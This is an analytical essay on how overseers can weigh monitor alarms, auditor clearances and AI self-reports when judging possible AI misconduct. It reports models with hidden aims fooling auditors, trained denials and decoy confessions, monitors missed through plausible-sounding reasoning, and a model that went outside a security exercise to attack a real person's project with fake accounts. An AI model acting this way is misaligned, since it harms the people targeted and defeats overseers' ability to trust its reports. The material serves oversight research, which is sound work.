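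Multiplying like this is wrong if the clerk and the monitor would both react to the same innocent oddity. A British jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He had multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. This assumed that the deaths were independent, although something in a family's genes or surroundings may make both more likely. An appeal court later overturned the conviction.

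To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1 per cent, the vendor would have to run about 3,000 honest logs without a false alarm.

### How sure the finance director has to be

An alarm that is probably false can still be a good reason to act. Let p be the chance that the agent is misbehaving, N the cost of acting needlessly against an honest agent, and M the cost of missing a dishonest one. Acting costs (1 − p) × N on average, because the cost arises only if the agent is honest. Doing nothing costs p × M on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N, which simplifies to:

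p > N ÷ (N + M)

This assumes that acting in time prevents the whole loss. If a pause would save only half the money, the director should count only that half in M.

Suppose a needless pause costs the company 1 unit in late fees and a missed theft costs 50. Pausing is then worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. After an alarm the chance is 8 per cent, so the director should pause the agent, even though it is probably honest. At 1,000 sessions a day, this means about one needless pause a day. Over ten days the company would spend about 10 units on needless pauses and save 45 on average, because it would have a 90 per cent chance of catching the one theft expected in that time.

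Suppose the director is considering permanently scrapping the agent and everything the company has built around it. If doing this to an honest agent would be as bad as missing a dishonest one, the threshold is 50 per cent, and 8 per cent is far too low. The monitor would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to justify scrapping the agent without other evidence. At the same detection rate, that means no more than one false alarm in about 11,000 honest sessions.

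Pausing the agent also weakens the case for scrapping it that evening. It can't pay anyone while paused, so waiting for the bank's records costs only another day of late fees.

The director will rarely know how common misconduct is, but may not need to know exactly. With these costs and this monitor, the pause is worthwhile if misconduct occurs in more than about 1 in 45,000 sessions. A director who is confident that it is more common than that can order the pause without settling whether the true figure is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000. The same uncertainty matters a great deal when deciding whether to scrap the agent, because at 1 in 1,000 the alarm would be about 47 per cent likely to be true, which is close to the threshold for scrapping it.

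### A clearance from an auditor that a bad model can fool

The release board starts from a higher risk. Suppose that, before the audit, there is a 10 per cent chance that the new model has a hidden aim. In tests, the AI auditor clears 95 per cent of sound models and wrongly clears 5 per cent of models trained to have hidden aims, which is better than the earlier auditor, which missed 20 out of 100. Before the clearance, the odds that the model is sound are 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5, or 19. Multiplying the two gives odds of 171 to 1 after the clearance, which leaves a risk of about 0.6 per cent that the model has a hidden aim.

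That calculation assumes the auditor would do as well on this model as it did on the test models. But a model with a real hidden aim may have learned to deceive auditors, or the auditor may have the same fault and fail to recognise it. Suppose that, if the new model is bad, there is a 30 per cent chance that one of these is true and the auditor is certain to clear it. In the other 70 per cent of cases, the auditor still misses 5 per cent of bad models. The chance that it clears a bad model is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio drops from 19 to about 2.8, and the remaining risk rises to about 3.8 per cent, more than six times the earlier figure.

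Better test scores would hardly help. If this kind of failure has probability q, a bad model will be cleared at least a fraction q of the time, however well the auditor does otherwise. The likelihood ratio is the chance of clearing a sound model, which is at most 1, divided by the chance of clearing a bad one, so it can't exceed 1 ÷ q. If q is 30 per cent, a clearance can multiply the odds that a model is safe by at most about 3.3, even if the auditor has never made a mistake in a test.

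| Chance (q) that a bad model is certain to be cleared | Likelihood ratio of this auditor's clearance | Remaining risk | Remaining risk if the auditor's test scores were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1% | 16 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 3.8% | 3.2% |

If releasing a bad model does 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, the board should hold the model back whenever the risk that it is bad is above about 2 per cent. It should therefore release the model if q is 10 per cent and hold it back if q is 30 per cent. The decision changes when q is about 13 per cent. For a model that could do catastrophic harm, a ratio of 50 is much too low, and the board might want the risk below 0.1 per cent. To release that model, the board would need q to be below 1 per cent, even with perfect test scores.

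The board has to estimate q from facts other than the auditor's test results, because the test models contain only hidden aims that people knew how to plant. These facts include whether the auditor and the new model come from the same developer, whether the new model could have learned how the audit works, and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The estimate will be rough, but leaving q out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero, a value the board has good reason to reject.

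Repeating the audit doesn't raise the limit either. It guards against chance misses, but a model that is certain to fool the auditor will fool it every time. A second auditor helps to the extent that the same model would not fool both.

Deception weakens the auditor's alarms much less than its clearances. With q at 30 per cent, the auditor flags 66.5 per cent of bad models instead of 95 per cent, while still flagging 5 per cent of sound ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls only from 19 to about 13. A board that worries about deception should therefore discount clearances heavily but still take the same auditor's alarms seriously.

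A similar limit applies to alarms, but it comes from a different kind of failure. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an honest payments agent has a habit, such as splitting large invoices, that always sets off the monitor but was missing from the vendor's test logs. The alarm can then multiply the odds of misconduct by no more than 100. The chance that the alarm is true falls below 1 per cent, which is too low to justify even the pause. Rerunning the monitor on altered logs can reveal such a habit within minutes, which is a strong practical reason to do it.

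### When honest and dishonest sources say the same thing

The model's excuse is that it misread the instruction not to delete the records. Suppose models that really misread such an instruction give this excuse 97 times out of 100, and models that deleted records on purpose give it just as often. The likelihood ratio is 97 ÷ 97, or 1, so the review panel should be exactly as suspicious as it was before it asked, however sincere the answer sounds.

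The Clark trial had the same feature. The jury had to choose between two murders and two natural deaths. Two children would be dead under either explanation, so the choice depended on other evidence and on how rare each explanation was to begin with. The paediatrician's figure covered only the rarity of two natural deaths, but double murders of infants are rare too.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a related result about systems that choose their statements strategically. If a system falsely claims that it can tell two inputs apart, a suitable test will expose the claim. But if it falsely claims that it can't, it can go on to behave exactly like a system that really can't, and no test of its behaviour will reveal the difference. Suppose the release board asks the new model whether it can tell an audit from ordinary use. A strategic model would answer no whether or not it could,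 so the board learns nothing from that answer. The theorem shows only that such concealment is possible. Testing is still worthwhile because a real model may be bad at concealment.

In June 2026, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (*RAILS*, 2026) gave nine AI models from four companies reports in which an AI agent claimed to have finished a job, and asked whether the agent should be paid. In 30 matched pairs, a good job and a defective one had the same task, the same fix and the same wording, so the reports contained no useful information for telling them apart. None of the nine models approved payment more often for the honest reports than for the deceptive ones, and several approved it slightly more often for the deceptive ones.

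That result was close to inevitable, because the researchers had written the twins to be indistinguishable. It is no evidence that real reports are equally uninformative, and a newer model could do no better on the same texts. The more interesting finding is that the judges behaved very differently when they had no way to tell good work from bad. Of the defective jobs supported only by the agent's word, Gemini 2.5 Flash cleared 96.7 per cent, Mistral Large 86.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.3 per cent. Four judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cleared none.

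Those four judges never approved a defective job on the agent's word alone, but they also refused the honest twins and cleared at most half of the legitimate work in the study. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first fact without showing that such a judge can recognise a defective job. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the overseer needs to know how often the judge approves defective work and how often it approves legitimate work.

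All nine judges caught every defect once they could read a log that named the failed tests. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan are promoting a payment system that would not settle payments on an agent's word alone, so the finding suits them, but it is hard to dispute. An agent can write "all tests passed" whether or not they did, while a log written by the testing software depends on the actual results.

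Judges that can see the work itself may gain little from the agent's account of it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three AI judges assess code written by 21 differently configured agents for 100 software problems. It compared three versions of each case: the code alone, the code with the agent's closing message, and the code with a message the same agent had written about another problem. Adding the agent's own message did not make the judges detectably more likely to accept bad code, and it made no clear difference to how often they accepted good code. The first result is reassuring, but it is an average, and effects for particular agents may have cancelled out. The experiment also does not measure how informative the messages were, since the judges may have ignored useful ones.

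A ratio of exactly 1 is an extreme case. Real self-reports do better if they track what happens inside the model, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Whether a high probability is enough

So far, a 90 per cent chance has counted the same wherever it came from. Many lawyers and philosophers think the source matters when the decision is about an individual. The usual illustration is a puzzle that the philosopher Jonathan Cohen published in 1977.

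In one version, the organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 have paid. There were no tickets, so no one who paid can prove it. The organisers sue John, knowing only that he was there. There is a 70 per cent chance that he didn't pay, and a civil court requires a probability of only more than 50 per cent. Yet it seems wrong for him to lose, because the organisers could use the same evidence to win against everyone in the seats, including the 300 who paid. Now suppose that a police officer saw John climb the fence, and that such witnesses are right about 70 per cent of the time. A court would find against him with little hesitation, though the chance of a mistake is the same.

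According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars have tried to explain why statistical evidence differs from eyewitness testimony. Few have defended the view that people are simply biased against statistical evidence. On that view, eyewitnesses are often unreliable, and a court that trusted good statistics would make fewer mistakes.

Thomson (1986) argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that the difference between the officer's report and the statistic is causal. If John climbed the fence, his climbing explains why the officer reports seeing him climb it, but not why 700 people hadn't paid. She calls evidence with a suitable causal link to the alleged act "individualized". Without it, she argues, a court that finds against John would be right only by luck, and it is unjust to impose a penalty on someone by luck. How sure the court must be of this link depends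 on how bad a mistake would be compared with a failure to act, which is the same comparison as between N and M.

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann objects to Thomson's requirement of a causal link with the case of Hannah, who is the first to climb the fence. Hundreds of people see her and follow, so her act causes the statistic that the organisers use against her. Yet it still seems unfair to find against her on that statistic alone. Thomson could reply that this causal link isn't "appropriate", as she requires. But she would then need to explain what makes a link appropriate, and her examples don't quite do that.

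**Sensitivity to the truth.** A second account depends on what the court would have believed if John had paid. The officer would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, so a court relying on that report would not have found against him. A court relying on the count of unpaid seats would still have found against him, because the count would have been practically the same. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false.

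"Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" argues that a court shouldn't accept more mistakes in order to have beliefs of a better kind. It asks readers which of two legal systems they would choose for their own children: one that convicts only on sensitive evidence, meaning evidence that would probably have been different if the defendant were innocent, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. It calls choosing the first a fetish. The paper's objection to finding John liable for sneaking into a stadium, when the only evidence is a seat count showing that most of the crowd didn't pay, is practical. If a court will find against him because of what the crowd did, he gains nothing by paying, so the law gives him no reason to obey it.

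Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, replies that a court often can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive. Suppose the officer did see John climb the fence but dislikes him so much that he would have lied if John had paid. His evidence is then insensitive, but nothing in the courtroom reveals this and the verdict seems proper. Conversely, in another of Blome-Tillmann's cases, Sarah always watches the game in a pub and goes into the stadium only because she sees a chance to get in free. If she hadn't sneaked in, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. So a verdict against her is sensitive, even if it rests only on her presence and the crowd statistic. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) maintain that their account, once clarified, can deal with such counterexamples.

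Smith proposes a test that a court can apply to the evidence it has. Evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if the claim's being false would call for more explanation than its being true. If the officer says he saw John on the fence but John had in fact paid, there must be some explanation, such as that the officer lied or mistook someone else for him. If the evidence is only statistical, John could be one of the 300 who paid without any need for explanation, because somebody had to be. Smith would require normic support, as well as a high enough probability, for any verdict against a defendant.

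Police sometimes find a suspect only by searching a DNA database for a profile that matches a sample from the crime scene. The chance of a coincidental match may be minute, but a coincidence needs no special explanation, so Smith's test would block a conviction on the match alone. He acknowledges this awkward consequence, and also that he has no principled account of why the law should care about normic support. The question about the two legal systems is therefore even harder for him to answer than for those who posed it, because they can at least appeal to incentives.

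None of the three accounts draws the line perfectly, but they agree about the ordinary cases. They also draw attention to whether the evidence depends on what this individual did, which a bare probability leaves out.

### A monitor's alarm and a score for the whole family

Suppose two finance directors each face a 90 per cent chance that their agent is diverting payments. The first has the monitor's alarm and the clerk's earlier query. The second has a risk score based only on the agent's model family, meaning the models its developer built from the same base. Investigators examined 100 agents from that family at other companies and found 90 diverting payments. Nobody has looked at what the second director's agent has done.

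The alarm is like the officer's testimony if it responds to the payments. The first director can check whether it does by rerunning the monitor on an altered log. This also answers much of Smith's complaint about sensitivity, because the director has a check that a court lacks when it can't rerun the rodeo with John paying.

The family score resembles the count of unpaid seats because it would be the same whatever this agent had done. If this agent turned out to be honest, that would need no explanation, because one in ten of the agents examined was honest.

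But agents running the same model differ somewhat from a rodeo crowd, because they share everything the model learned in training, while the spectators decided separately whether to pay. If investigators trace the 90 thefts to a fault in that training, the fault would also explain a theft by this agent. Thomson allows for evidence of this kind. In her main example, a taxi of unknown colour causes a crash, and one company owns most of the taxis in town. She doesn't consider its market share enough evidence against the company, but evidence that it had given its drivers a drunken party that evening would be individualised, because the party would help explain the crash. Similarly, the second director's score becomes much better evidence once somebody identifies the fault and confirms that this agent's model has it.

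The argument about incentives also applies here, but to the developer rather than the agent. If customers judge every model by its family's record, a developer who spends money repairing one model gets no credit for it. A score that takes account of that model's own behaviour would give the developer a reason to repair it.

The second director doesn't need to wait for any of this before pausing the agent. Carmakers recall every car of a type when the brakes keep failing, without first proving that each car is faulty. Even scrapping the agent based on the family score would wrong nobody, so the decision should depend on the probability that the agent is at fault and the consequences of each choice. Checking the agent's own payments first is still sensible if it takes little effort, because they could easily raise or lower that probability.

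Dismissing an accounts clerk is different. If the only evidence were that 90 per cent of clerks at similar branches had stolen, the company would be punishing this clerk for what other people did, and an honest clerk could have done nothing to avoid dismissal. The company should require strong evidence that depends on what this clerk did. A monitor's accusations would depend on that, but if theft were as rare as in the payments case, a monitor with the error rates given earlier would be wrong in eleven out of twelve of them.

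## What a model's statements about itself can show

The model's excuse that it misread the instruction is useless to the review panel if models that deleted records on purpose would give the same excuse just as often. Whether they would depends on what causes models to give it, which researchers have begun to study directly.

### Two conditions for a self-report to count as evidence

Šekrst requires self-reports to meet two conditions. The *reference condition* is that the "I" in a self-report refers to the system producing it. The *causation condition* is that the state described in the report helped to produce the report. For example, when somebody says it is raining, the rain is usually part of the reason they say so, but listeners can't learn about the weather from a recording of that sentence played on another day. The test for causation is whether the report would have changed if the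 state had been different and the question the same.

She applied this to statements about consciousness from two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. She ran the same forty items on 66 checkpoints and on the later stages of OLMo 2's training, collected about 90,000 continuations, and counted telltale phrases in the training text.

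After pretraining alone, the models failed the reference condition. One Pythia model wrote about itself as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, all by accident. When a prompt asked whether it was conscious, it continued the text as an interviewee or someone discussing meditation would. The pretrained OLMo model sometimes wrote as an AI, but 74 per cent of those passages came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot.

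OLMo learned its usual way of describing itself during post-training. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) that Pythia learned from. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to OLMo's pretraining text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the sample dialogues used to train OLMo as an assistant. Even after post-training, OLMo's answers depended heavily on the prompt. It answered no in 23 of 25 runs when simply asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked for a diary entry written as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25.

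Šekrst trusts trained denials no more than trained affirmations, because the people who chose which answers to reward would have rewarded the same denial whether it was true or false. A company that quotes its model's denial to reassure the public is therefore, in effect, quoting its own training data.

Her models were tiny by current standards, and she claims only that nobody has shown the causation condition to hold for them. People learn how to talk about pain from other people, yet their reports still vary with how much something hurts. To show the same for a model, researchers would have to identify an internal state without relying on the model's reports, change it while keeping the prompt fixed, and see whether the reports change.

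Šekrst treats this as a question of admissibility, so a report that fails should be left out of the record. That rule makes sense for public claims about consciousness, because readers may take a fluent denial at face value. It is too strict for the review panel, which can use the excuse as a lead without believing it.

### The case against dismissing self-reports wholesale

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, objects that people treat chatbots' statements inconsistently. On most subjects, people treat what a chatbot says as testimony rather than as an instrument reading. They challenge it, accept its corrections and rely on it. But when a model describes its inner states, many of them refuse to consider the statement at all. Petruzella calls this prejudgment because the refusal depends on the topic and not on anything about the particular statement.

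Petruzella accepts that training makes a model's self-reports suspect, whether developers train it to deny being conscious, to claim consciousness or to express uncertainty. Petruzella asks only for a fair procedure. Listeners should ask whether the source is reliable, sincere and well placed to know, and adjust their trust to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the source's track record on similar claims. The mere fact that the speaker is a machine should neither raise nor lower that trust.

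The double standard has a better justification than Petruzella's critique suggests. Developers can check a model's answer about the date of a battle against a history book and correct the model in training. They can't do that with its statements about experience, so those statements have no track record. Petruzella agrees that the difference is real but thinks it is less decisive than it looks.

The advice about track records is useful for judging the model's excuse that it misread an instruction. Such a misreading is an operational matter, like being unsure of an answer, and engineers already check models' statements of uncertainty against results. But a track record requires cases in which somebody knows what was happening inside the model.

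### Planting a state and asking about it

Researchers can create such cases by putting the state into the model themselves. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for other words. The resulting pattern roughly represents bread. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything.

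A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary versions of Claude never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result.

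This meets the causation condition in a very narrow domain, as Šekrst acknowledges. A correct report is strong evidence that somebody injected something. A denial has almost no value as evidence, because the model misses about four injections in five. The rest of what the model says may be invented. For instance, Opus 4.1 described injected thoughts as standing out unnaturally, which the experiment could not confirm.

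Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles the excuse. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations just before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. So the model's answer about its own intention depended partly on its earlier internal state, which is what the review panel would want. The experiment also shows that a model can give a wrong account of its intentions without any sign of lying.

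Three follow-ups tested models whose weights are public. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identified which parts of the network do the detecting. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tried 821 concepts on two very large models.

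| Experiment | Model and condition | Injections detected | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | about 20%, with the right concept | 0 in 100 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | the same, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | not given |
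| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | the same, after reading that AI introspection is possible | 39.9% | up by 0.6% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 in 30 |

The jump to 63.8 per cent came from removing the activity pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests. Models apparently learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse, and this habit hides some true detections but also prevents false ones. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo first became able to tell injections from ordinary trials when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. In Šekrst's much smaller OLMo model, the same kind of training halved claims of consciousness. An overseer should therefore give little weight to a standard assistant's statement that it noticed nothing unusual.

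Models can also detect that something happened more easily than they can identify what it was. Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model named the injected concept correctly in only 13.9 per cent of trials, even at the layer where it did best. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Injections also produced absurd claims in some settings. In one, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as if it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so the detection was probably real, but the content looked like a guess produced because some answer was required. In the review panel's case, "I misread the instruction" may likewise be a stock answer from a model that detects only that something went wrong.

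*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites work suggesting that models can't reliably tell tampering with their activations from changes to their input. If so, they may be detecting an anomaly without representing it as something inside them. This distinction matters for theories of introspection, but it matters less to an overseer, who mainly needs the report to depend on the fault.

A self-report is worth more than an outside reading of the same record only if the model has information that the outsider lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Their answers followed the style of the text they had just written instead of the setting itself, and a different model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well. The review panel can run the same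 check by giving the log of the deletion to an unrelated model and asking why the first model did it. If the unrelated model also suggests a misread instruction, the first model's excuse may be only a plausible reading of the log.

Training a model to introspect doesn't necessarily help. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary training on correct self-reports taught models to give the right answers without using the state they were reporting on. The problem went away when the researchers also altered the state during training, which presumably left the models with no shortcut. A developer that advertises a model's accurate self-reports should therefore show that the reports change when somebody changes the state.

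### Training models to own up

A model's ability to report on itself is of little use if its reports aren't honest. In *self-report fine-tuning*, developers train a model to admit simple mistakes and hope that it will also be honest in other situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question, wrongly in half of the cases, and then answered truthfully when the user asked whether it had been correct.

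They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden aim, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep the aim secret. When they questioned it afterwards, it nearly always admitted having one. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed aims and false admissions, was 0.98. The untrained model scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden aim. False admissions were at most 1 per cent. The trained model revealed 28 to 100 per cent of the details of its aim, depending on the task.

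The hidden aims were instructions in the prompt, so the model's only reason to conceal them was that it had been told to. Li and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for aims a model acquires in training. They also found that, after training, the model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones in 61 per cent of tests, down from 72. Some of the confessions may therefore have occurred because the model had become less likely to obey the instruction to stay silent.

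Chaurasia, Tan and Li measured a more serious side effect in 2026. A model trained with the original method gave wrong answers to 43 per cent of the factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly, because it had learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. They also tried training on mistakes the model made naturally, which cut the error rate to 11 per cent but lost much of the honesty. When a prompt told this second model to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, it confessed only 5 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones, no better than the untrained model. For now, the method is better suited to a copy of the model kept for auditing than to the model that does the work.

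*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes how Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in 2025 to add a separate *confession* after the main answer. The reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. This removes one obvious reason to lie during training, since the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. But a model would still have a reason to lie if it had an aim it wanted to keep and an honest confession would lead developers to train that aim away.

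Dietz and colleagues' own method uses a separate "honest persona" to produce the confession. The persona is a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model works. Afterwards they switch it on and ask it to review what the model has just done. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a scoring system and never admit it. The persona flagged 96.6 per cent of the faulty responses and 4.7 per cent of the clean ones. Without the persona, the model admitted nothing. An ordinary Llama model that reviewed the same responses from the outside caught 46.1 per cent of the faulty ones.

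Split Personality Training is the only one of these methods with a detailed test on a fault that was trained into the model along with a habit of denying it. Such a model may believe its denials, however. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving point out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of deliberately flawed models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Dietz and colleagues have a good answer to this worry in their own case, because the persona often named the exact quirk, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. The persona's training included no examples of the quirks, so it must have drawn on what the flawed model had learned.

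The figures still somewhat overstate performance. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts. More importantly, nobody had trained the flawed model to fool this persona. Researchers have mostly tested self-report fine-tuning on lies that a prompt requested, and Cooney and colleagues give a reason to expect worse results on lies that training instilled. They tested lie detectors that read a model's activations or word probabilities. Typical accuracy fell from 81–85 per cent on prompted lies to 50–65 per cent on trained ones, where guessing would score 50.

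### Whether a confession deserves more trust than a reassurance

Human confessions are persuasive largely because confessing can harm the speaker. American courts make an exception to the hearsay rule for statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. A reassurance may benefit the speaker, so listeners have less reason to believe it.

That reasoning mostly fails for a model that developers have trained to confess, because they rewarded it for admissions. Its admission doesn't show that it overcame a reason to stay silent. It may also confess to things it hasn't done because investigators seem to expect it. Tests are therefore needed to show how much its confessions are worth as evidence. In the Llama test, the honest persona was about 20 times as likely to flag a faulty response as a clean one, so its flags are useful evidence whether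 or not the model had a reason to stay silent.

On the same figures, a reassurance from the persona was just as informative, since the persona was 28 times as likely to pass a clean response as a faulty one. But reassurances are much more vulnerable to deception. If a model learned to fool the persona, more of its faulty responses would pass as clean, while false confessions need not become more common. An overseer should still trust a confession more than a reassurance, though for a different reason than a court would.

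A minor confession can also hide something worse. Li and colleagues gave models a harmless second aim to mention if questioning went badly. When they forced Claude Sonnet 4 to begin its answer with an admission, it mentioned this decoy in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. After self-report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mentioned it in only 10 to 32 per cent. Investigators should check whether a minor confession accounts for everything in the log before they close the case.

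### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into computer systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real person's software project, set up several fake accounts to press that person to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

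Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood the situation. The review panel faces a very similar problem. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs from each version, they let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet. In others, they stopped and asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

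With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and against the rules, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its conduct. The gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

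The direct answers were not lies, and many were correct, but they didn't predict what the model would do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long and difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training to test this. An overseer who interviews a model about its principles may therefore get sound answers and still learn little about how it behaves when carrying out tasks.

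The researchers listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers keep one. In 12 per cent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its world was artificial, although the date was correct. All 15 arguments favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and think that training may have favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish the task.

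That pattern is a problem for anyone who relies on a monitor. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that checks for signs of guilt won't find any if the model has already justified the action in its reasoning.

*Trilemma* (2026) found something similar in AI agents that could reach their goal only by misleading someone, revealing a secret or refusing to explain. Of 20 agents that recognised a claim as false and sent it anyway, 18 first argued their doubts away, and 12 of those came to treat the claim as true. A one-sentence instruction to be honest only reduced the number of false claims sent from 30 to 28. It reduced the evidence of dishonesty more, because the agents recognised only 12 of the 28 claims as false beforehand, compared with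 21 of the 30 sent without the instruction.

Järviniemi and colleagues admit that the Mythos 5 experiments used simulations and that much of the analysis relies on the models' own reasoning and answers. These limitations affect their explanation, which depends on what the model's reasoning reveals, much more than their finding of a gap between words and actions, because they could observe both.

### Judging the excuse

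The review panel has been choosing between an honest misreading and a deliberate deletion. Mythos 5's behavior suggests the model may instead have read the instruction correctly and then found a bad reason why it didn't apply, for example that the records looked like test data. If asked about it later, the model could call this a misreading. But rewording the instruction might not fix the problem, since even "DO NOT ATTACK" did not always stop Mythos 5.

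The excuse alone should carry almost no weight. It fits all three explanations, the model has no track record with excuses of this kind, and a stock apology would look the same. The panel also should not conclude that the model is lying, because nothing in the excuse supports that.

The panel's staff can borrow the institute's method. They would restore the model to the moment before the deletion, using the same version, the full log and a realistic copy of the database. They would let it continue in 25 runs, and in another 25 they would stop and ask it whether its instructions allow it to delete these records. Suppose the model answers no in 24 of the runs where they ask, but deletes the records in 20 of the others. It could evidently understand the instruction, so a simple misreading seems unlikely to explain the deletion.

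But the question itself may have drawn the model's attention to a line it had overlooked, so the staff should also reword the instruction and run the task without asking the model anything. If the deletions stop, the model had probably overlooked or misunderstood the original wording, and the panel has good reason to put it back to work with the new wording. If they continue, the panel should keep the model away from live data, whatever it says about its motives. Either way, the panel bases its decision on what the model did in the runs and uses the excuse only to choose what to test.

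If the staff can't restore the model, the panel should decide as if it had never heard the excuse. The model shouldn't get credit for admitting the deletion, which was already in the log. The panel didn't know only whether the deletion was intentional, and on that point the model offered reassurance rather than an admission.

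## What a monitor's verdict is worth, and whether a second one confirms it

A review panel can learn little from asking a model why it deleted records, compared with watching what the model does. A payments monitor watches an agent's actions from the start, so it never has to rely on the agent's explanations. A finance director still has to decide how far to trust the monitor's verdict, which depends partly on what the monitor can see.

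### Actions, written reasoning and internal activity

The payments monitor can read the amount, date and account number of every transfer. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, summarises a May report for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts. The report treats watching actions alone as a minimum form of monitoring, which works where the harmful action is obviously incriminating. A payment to an account the bank has already linked to fraud would be incriminating, but a payment to a new supplier wouldn't, because honest agents make those too.

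Most current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Taylor rates it the most informative signal that monitors currently have. If the agent writes that an account isn't the supplier's and then pays it anyway, the monitor has strong evidence of intent. But a model can also reach a bad action through reasoning that sounds acceptable, as Mythos 5 did.

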